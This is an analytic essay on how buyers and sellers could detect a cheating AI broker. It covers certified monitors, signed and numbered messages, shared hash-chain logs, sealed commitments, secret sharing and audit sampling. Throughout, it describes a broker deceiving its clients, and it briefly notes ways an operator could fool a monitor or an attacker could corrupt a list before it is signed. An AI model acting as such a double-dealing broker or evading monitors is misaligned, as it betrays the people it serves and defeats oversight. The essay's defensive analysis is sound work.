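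A monitor from another company isn't necessarily neutral. One paid by the buyer could use what it reads to help the buyer, and one paid per alarm has a reason to raise too many. Any monitor that reads both sides' confidential information has the same secrets as the broker, so the parties need to know who employs it and what it may disclose.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a way to monitor chains of agents that could help here. When agent A gives work to B, and B passes some of it to C, A may be unable to watch C directly. A can instead check how well B monitors C, relying on a trusted third party to certify B's methods. In a brokered sale, the buyer and seller could rely on an outside body to certify the monitor, without either reading the broker's reasoning about the other.

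The certifier should test the monitor as well as read its documentation. It could slip 100 simulated deals with known misconduct, and several hundred honest ones, into the broker's ordinary traffic. The operator shouldn't know which deals are simulated. If the monitor reported only 20 of the 100 bad deals, the parties would know that a lack of alerts is weak evidence of honesty. The honest deals would show how often the monitor raised false alarms. The certifier would need to repeat the test after every change to the broker or the monitor.

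*Intelligent AI Delegation* also describes checks on encrypted data. The operator would run an agreed check and only the person who requested it could decrypt the result, so the operator couldn't recognize and suppress an alarm. But the operator would still supply the data, and could submit the reasoning or activations of an honest model that had never handled the sale.

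## Records that both sides can check

An operator can feed a monitor false data, but it can't edit messages the buyer and seller have already saved. If the broker told them different things, their records will contradict each other. The parties can compare those records in several ways, from a phone call after the sale to cryptography that hides every figure from the broker. Most of these methods come from auctions, online advertising and teams of AI agents, and nobody seems to have tried them on an AI intermediary that was cheating two clients.

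### Comparing notes after the deal

The simplest check is for the buyer and the seller to show each other what they received. Comparing the two payments exposes a hidden spread. Comparing all the messages also exposes offers the broker dropped and insults it invented. The comparison does not reveal a leaked limit or a secret payment, because both sets of messages still agree. It also comes too late to stop the deal.

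How many people must compare notes to catch an operator breaking its promised rule depends on the rule. Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, study how much information participants must pool to do this. Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *Auditability in School Choice*, apply the idea to school places. In one system, applicants choose schools in a fixed order, and for any deviation, some pair of applicants can prove that the authority broke the rule. For example, a pair can prove it if the later applicant holds a place that the earlier one wanted and didn't get. Under other common systems, some deviations stay hidden unless applicants pool far more information. Similarly, a broker's promise to propose the midpoint is easier to check than a vague promise to help.

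Matching records is harder when there are millions of them. In a 2020 study for ISBA, which represents British advertisers, the accounting firm PwC tried to trace online ads from advertiser to publisher. It could match only 31 million of 267 million ad impressions, partly because companies recorded them in different ways, and it couldn't say where 15% of the money had gone. This didn't mean anyone had taken the money, as VideoWeek (2023) points out. According to ISBA's *Second Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study*, more standardised records later raised the match rate from 12% to 58% and cut the unexplained share to 3%. An AI broker should therefore give every offer a number that both parties can see, because otherwise a gap between their records may only mean that they keep records differently.

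### Confirming the final terms directly

Before signing, the parties could exchange a short form through a channel the broker doesn't run. It would state the price, the main terms and every fee. In the sale between 80 and 120, one form would show 115 and the other 85, while both parties could still walk away.

The forms would still match if the broker had leaked a limit, taken a secret payment, dropped an offer or invented an insult. Adding a line where each party lists the last offer it made would catch some of the dropped offers. The seller would see "95, closing within a week" for the first time and ask why the broker never mentioned it.

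### Signed messages

A digital signature is a code that the writer computes from a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. If the buyer signs "I'm not comfortable with clause 4", the broker can't pass off "the buyer finds clause 4 insulting" as the buyer's own words.

Signatures expose altered messages, whether the broker changed a price or the tone. They don't expose missing ones unless the parties also number their messages, so that a seller who receives 1, 2 and 4 knows to ask about 3. Neither signatures nor numbering reveals leaks or side payments. The broker should sign its own remarks too, so that it can't later deny having made them.

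Parties can't assume that their software does any of this. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's A2A, a widely used standard for communication between AI agents, lets an agent sign the card that identifies it but defines no way to sign its messages. Signing also conflicts with much of an AI mediator's work, because even an honest summary changes the signed text and so invalidates the signature. The mediator could, however, deliver its summary with a signed list of the essential terms.

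Chen and colleagues tested signed lists in teams of AI agents serving one user. One agent listed the requirements in the user's request, and ordinary software signed the list and checked the team's final decision against it. In runs where an attacker tampered with messages or planted false instructions, the share of decisions that broke a requirement fell from 69.4% to 9.0% with the model Qwen3-8B. The software missed no changes to signed lists in transit.

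The weak point was the moment before signing. When the researchers added one malicious line at that stage, bad decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with the same model, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another, gemma-4-12b. In every such case the list was already wrong when the software signed it. In a brokered sale, the buyer and the seller should therefore write and sign their own terms, because if the broker writes the list, the signature protects the broker's version.

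A signature also doesn't make a claim true. *PCM* (2026) proposes that agents back their claims with entries from a log they can't write to. Under a similar rule, a broker that mentioned a rival offer of 117 would have to attach the rival's signed message, though it could still invent the rival.

### A log with only one version

Each entry in a hash chain contains a short code computed from the entry before it. *InterSAGE* (2026) uses signed chains of this kind to record what AI agents do. If a broker deleted the buyer's offer of a quick close, every later code would change and no longer match the parties' saved copies.

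But the broker could keep two logs from the beginning, one for each party, with no broken links in either. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in conversations between a user and an AI service. The user and the service both sign a code that summarises the whole record, and the user's devices send these codes directly to each other. If the service has shown two devices different histories, the signed codes conflict and the user has proof. A buyer and a seller could compare codes in the same way after each round. To keep conversations private, each could hold its own entries in full and only the codes for everyone else's.

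The computing cost is small. In one realistic test, the security data took up 0.9% of extra storage.

A shared log exposes false reports, late or missing offers, and invented insults once somebody is allowed to read both sides' entries. It also protects honest brokers, including those wrongly flagged by a statistical screen. *AUDITA* (2026) describes an older system called PeerReview, in which computers sign and log all their messages and witnesses audit the logs. In this system, a computer that behaved correctly can always defend itself against a false accusation.

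### Sealed offers in the 80 and 120 sale

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The sender computes

c = Commit(m, r)

where m is the message and r is a long random number. The sender hands over c now and reveals m and r later, when anyone can repeat the calculation. Nobody can learn m from c, and the sender can't find a different message that gives the same code. Without the random number, a curious seller could try every price from 80 to 120 until one matched.

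Suppose each party sends the other a code for every message before giving the message itself to the broker. The broker reports as usual, and the parties open the envelopes after closing. Here are four possible cases:

| Inside the envelope | What the broker reported | What the opening exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Seller: "I'll take 100" | "The seller won't go below 118" | A false report, which is double-dealing |
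| Buyer: "95, and I can close within a week" | "The buyer offers 95" | A missing term, which may be selective relaying |
| Buyer: "I'm not comfortable with clause 4" | "The buyer finds clause 4 insulting" | An invented insult, which may be manufactured escalation |
| Seller, after a tip from the broker: "I want 118" | "The seller wants 118" | Nothing |

In the last case the broker leaked the buyer's limit and then reported the seller's demand accurately. To find the leak, an investigator would need the broker's private messages to the seller.

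The envelopes also protect the broker from false claims by the parties. A buyer who regrets paying 118 can't later claim to have offered a quick close, because no earlier code will match that offer.

### Fines for envelopes that stay shut

A party can refuse to open an envelope, and a dishonest auctioneer can profit from that. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) starts with a second-price auction in which everyone seals a bid, the auctioneer forwards the codes to all the bidders, and then everyone opens. She has to seal any fake bids before she knows the real ones. But the auction has to continue if a bidder disappears, and the obvious rule, counting an unopened bid as zero, lets her seal several fake bids and open only the ones that benefit her.

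Their example is easier to compare with the earlier sale if the amounts are 60 times larger. One real bidder values the item at 60 or 120, with equal probability, and the minimum price is 60. The auctioneer seals a fake bid of 120 and decides whether to open it after seeing the real bid. Ferreira and Weinberg's solution is to fine anyone who leaves a bid unopened and pay the fine to the winner. The table shows what the auctioneer earns:

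| | Bidder's value is 60 | Bidder's value is 120 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest auction | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fake bid, no fine | 60, by leaving it shut | 120, by opening it | 90 |
| Fake bid, fine of 60 | 0 either way | 120, by opening it | 60 |

With the fine, she earns nothing when the bidder's value is low. If she reveals the fake bid, she loses the sale, and if she keeps it sealed, the fine cancels out the price she receives. As a result, cheating no longer earns her more than honesty.

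The fine needed depends on how common very high values are. If everyone knows the most that any bidder could pay, a fine slightly above that amount is enough. If there is no such maximum, Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a fine equal to the best minimum price works for distributions with a "monotone hazard rate", in which high values become rare at least as fast as in an exponential distribution.

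The fines become impractical when high values are more common. Suppose doubling the price leaves a quarter of the bidders willing to pay. With ten bidders, the paper's formula gives a fine of 160,000 times the minimum price to limit the auctioneer's gain from cheating to about 1%. A smaller fine might be enough, but the paper proves that for some distributions in this broader class, no fine removes the gain completely.

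If doubling the price halves the number of willing bidders, the method fails altogether. Every price then earns the same on average, because the higher price exactly offsets the lost sales. The auctioneer can seal a series of fake bids, each far above the last and all so high that she hardly ever pays a fine. With one real bidder and five fake bids, she earns at least 4.6 times the honest revenue on average, however large the fine.

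Some of the difficulty arises because the auctioneer carries the codes. She can hide bidder A from bidder B, learn A's bid first, and then send B a sealed fake bid that depends on A's. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) prevents this by having bidders post everything where all of them see it at once. Suitable fines then remove the gain from cheating for many of the heavier-tailed distributions too, but not all. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg, 2022) covers every distribution with a finite best price, using an auction that may take more than two rounds. All three papers assume the auctioneer wants only revenue, so their guarantees don't cover one who takes a bribe from a bidder.

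### Splitting a secret between mediators

The parties could also avoid telling any single mediator their limits by splitting each limit into two random-looking numbers. The seller might split a limit of 80 into 631 and 449, which add up to 1,080, or 80 if everyone ignores the thousands. The buyer might split a limit of 120 into 275 and 845 in the same way.

| | Mediator 1 | Mediator 2 | Both together |
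|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's limit | 631 | 449 | 80 |
| Buyer's limit | 275 | 845 | 120 |
| Sum | 906 | 294 | 200 |

Each mediator adds up its own column and announces the total. The two totals add up to 200, and half of that is the honest price of 100. Neither mediator has learned either limit, but if they compare their columns, they can recover both limits by adding the two parts of each.

Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025), in *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, built a system of this kind for negotiations over many issues. One mediator generates candidate agreements. The other two hold the shares and work out together whether each candidate raises the parties' total benefit, without seeing anyone's preferences. An earlier version by other researchers showed everyone the sequence of candidates, from which an observer could guess the parties' preferences.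 The new system reveals only the final agreement and its total value.

The extra secrecy requires a lot of time and communication. With 17 negotiating agents, the calculation took about three hours, compared with 11 minutes for the earlier version, and used up to 2.3 terabytes of communication. With two agents, the timed steps took about a minute. All the programs ran on one laptop, so a real network would add delays.

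The design assumes that the mediators follow the procedure and that the two that hold shares don't collude. If one company runs both, the split doesn't protect anyone from that company. In principle, the parties could do without mediators. Under the conditions in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), two parties who might each cheat can't in general replace a mediator just by talking to each other, but they can come close to replacing one if they use cryptography.

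Secret computation also can't hide what the answer reveals. A buyer who knows the price is the midpoint of the two limits, and whose own limit was 120, can work out from a price of 100 that the seller's limit was 80. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* notes that nothing can force a party to enter its true input. If the same buyer had entered 100 instead of 120, the price would have been 90. The method stops a single mediator from leaking information or reporting it falsely, but it works on numbers, so it can't handle the conversations that are part of a mediator's job.

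### What the broker knew and what rule it followed

Some newer systems check each message before delivering it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) put a program between negotiating agents to send back any message that breaks the agreed procedure, such as a bid revealed before the auction closes. They tested two fairly small Llama models, with 30 runs of each version. Agents that used structured messages always reached a deal, and checking messages made the results more consistent.

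These checks verify a message's form but not its honesty. "I can't go above 95" has the right form whether or not it is true. In an auction where bidding one's true value is the best strategy, one model did so in all 30 runs and the other in only one, although every bid passed through the same system. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes an exchange that also checks formats and keeps an audit trail, but the paper's tests used scripted programs and measured speed and capacity.

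A more useful check would be attestation, which means proving a particular fact to a suspicious party. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) uses a theoretical model to separate two facts that people might want a pricing agent to prove: its estimate of the item's value and the rule it used to set the price. Suppose a seller's agent promises to leave the buyer 20% of the item's value, and the buyer's agent insists on 20%. The seller's agent estimates the value at 150 and asks for 120. The buyer's agent estimates it at 125 and will pay at most 100. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule won't produce a deal, because the two agents disagree about the value, but evidence behind the estimate of 150 might help them agree. If the buyer instead suspects the agent of overcharging, the buyer needs proof of the rule. Neither kind of proof establishes the item's actual value.

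A broker that promises to set the price midway between the buyer's and seller's limits should have to prove both that it applied this rule and that it used the true limits. If the buyer's limit is 120 and the broker uses a false limit of 116 for the seller, it can apply the rule correctly and still get the wrong price, 118.

Xie also suggests checking a price against a sealed limit without unsealing it. The check should give only a rough answer. If it reports that a price of 115 is 5 too high, anyone can work out that the limit was 110.

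Operators may not pay for enough proof that the other side can check, because much of the benefit goes to that side. In one of Xie's numerical examples, however, the seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before subtracting the cost of the proof, because buyers who can check the rule no longer need such strict limits.

### What nobody wrote down

Even a perfect log won't include a hint the broker's owner gave the seller over lunch, or a payment made through another company. Bank records or an insider might reveal these.

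Bad advice does appear in the log, but the entry is the same whether the broker lied or made an honest mistake. Suppose the broker tells the seller to accept 85 because prices are about to fall, and prices then rise. To look for signs of a lie, an auditor can check whether the broker gave the buyer the opposite forecast, or whether its mistakes across many deals usually help the same side.

### Who should read the record

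Opening every record to both parties would catch the most lies, but it could also defeat the purpose of having a mediator. If a buyer and seller trade every month and know that each will see what the other confided, they have as much reason to mislead the mediator as they have to mislead each other. Suppose the seller claims it won't accept less than 105, and the buyer claims it won't pay more than 95. The mediator finds no room for a deal, and the parties lose 40 units of surplus even if the mediator was honest.

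Two alternatives keep the secrets from the other side:

| Who reads the full record | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties, after every deal | Each can spot false claims about itself | People stop confiding |
| An independent auditor, for a random sample | Finds misconduct that nobody suspected | The auditor learns the same secrets as the broker |
| An auditor, only after a complaint | Exposes the fewest secrets and costs the least | Victims who notice nothing don't complain |

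Complaints alone would work best for detecting manufactured escalation, because an angry party at least knows something went wrong. They would work badly for hidden favouritism, since people may not notice a bad price, as Anthropic's market experiment suggested.

A small random sample can catch a broker that cheats repeatedly. If an auditor reads a random 5% of deals and always recognises misconduct, a broker that cheats in 20 deals has a 36% chance of escaping detection (0.95<sup>20</sup>). If it cheats in 60, the chance falls to about 5%. A broker that cheats only once, in its most valuable sale, will probably escape detection unless somebody complains.

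The most sensible arrangement is probably to seal every record and have an auditor open a small random sample, plus others after a complaint. The buyer and the seller would agree to this before confiding anything, and the auditor would report only whether the broker had kept its promises, without revealing either side's limit. The broker must not choose the sample or know it in advance, so the parties could use a public lottery draw, held after each sale closes, to select the records.
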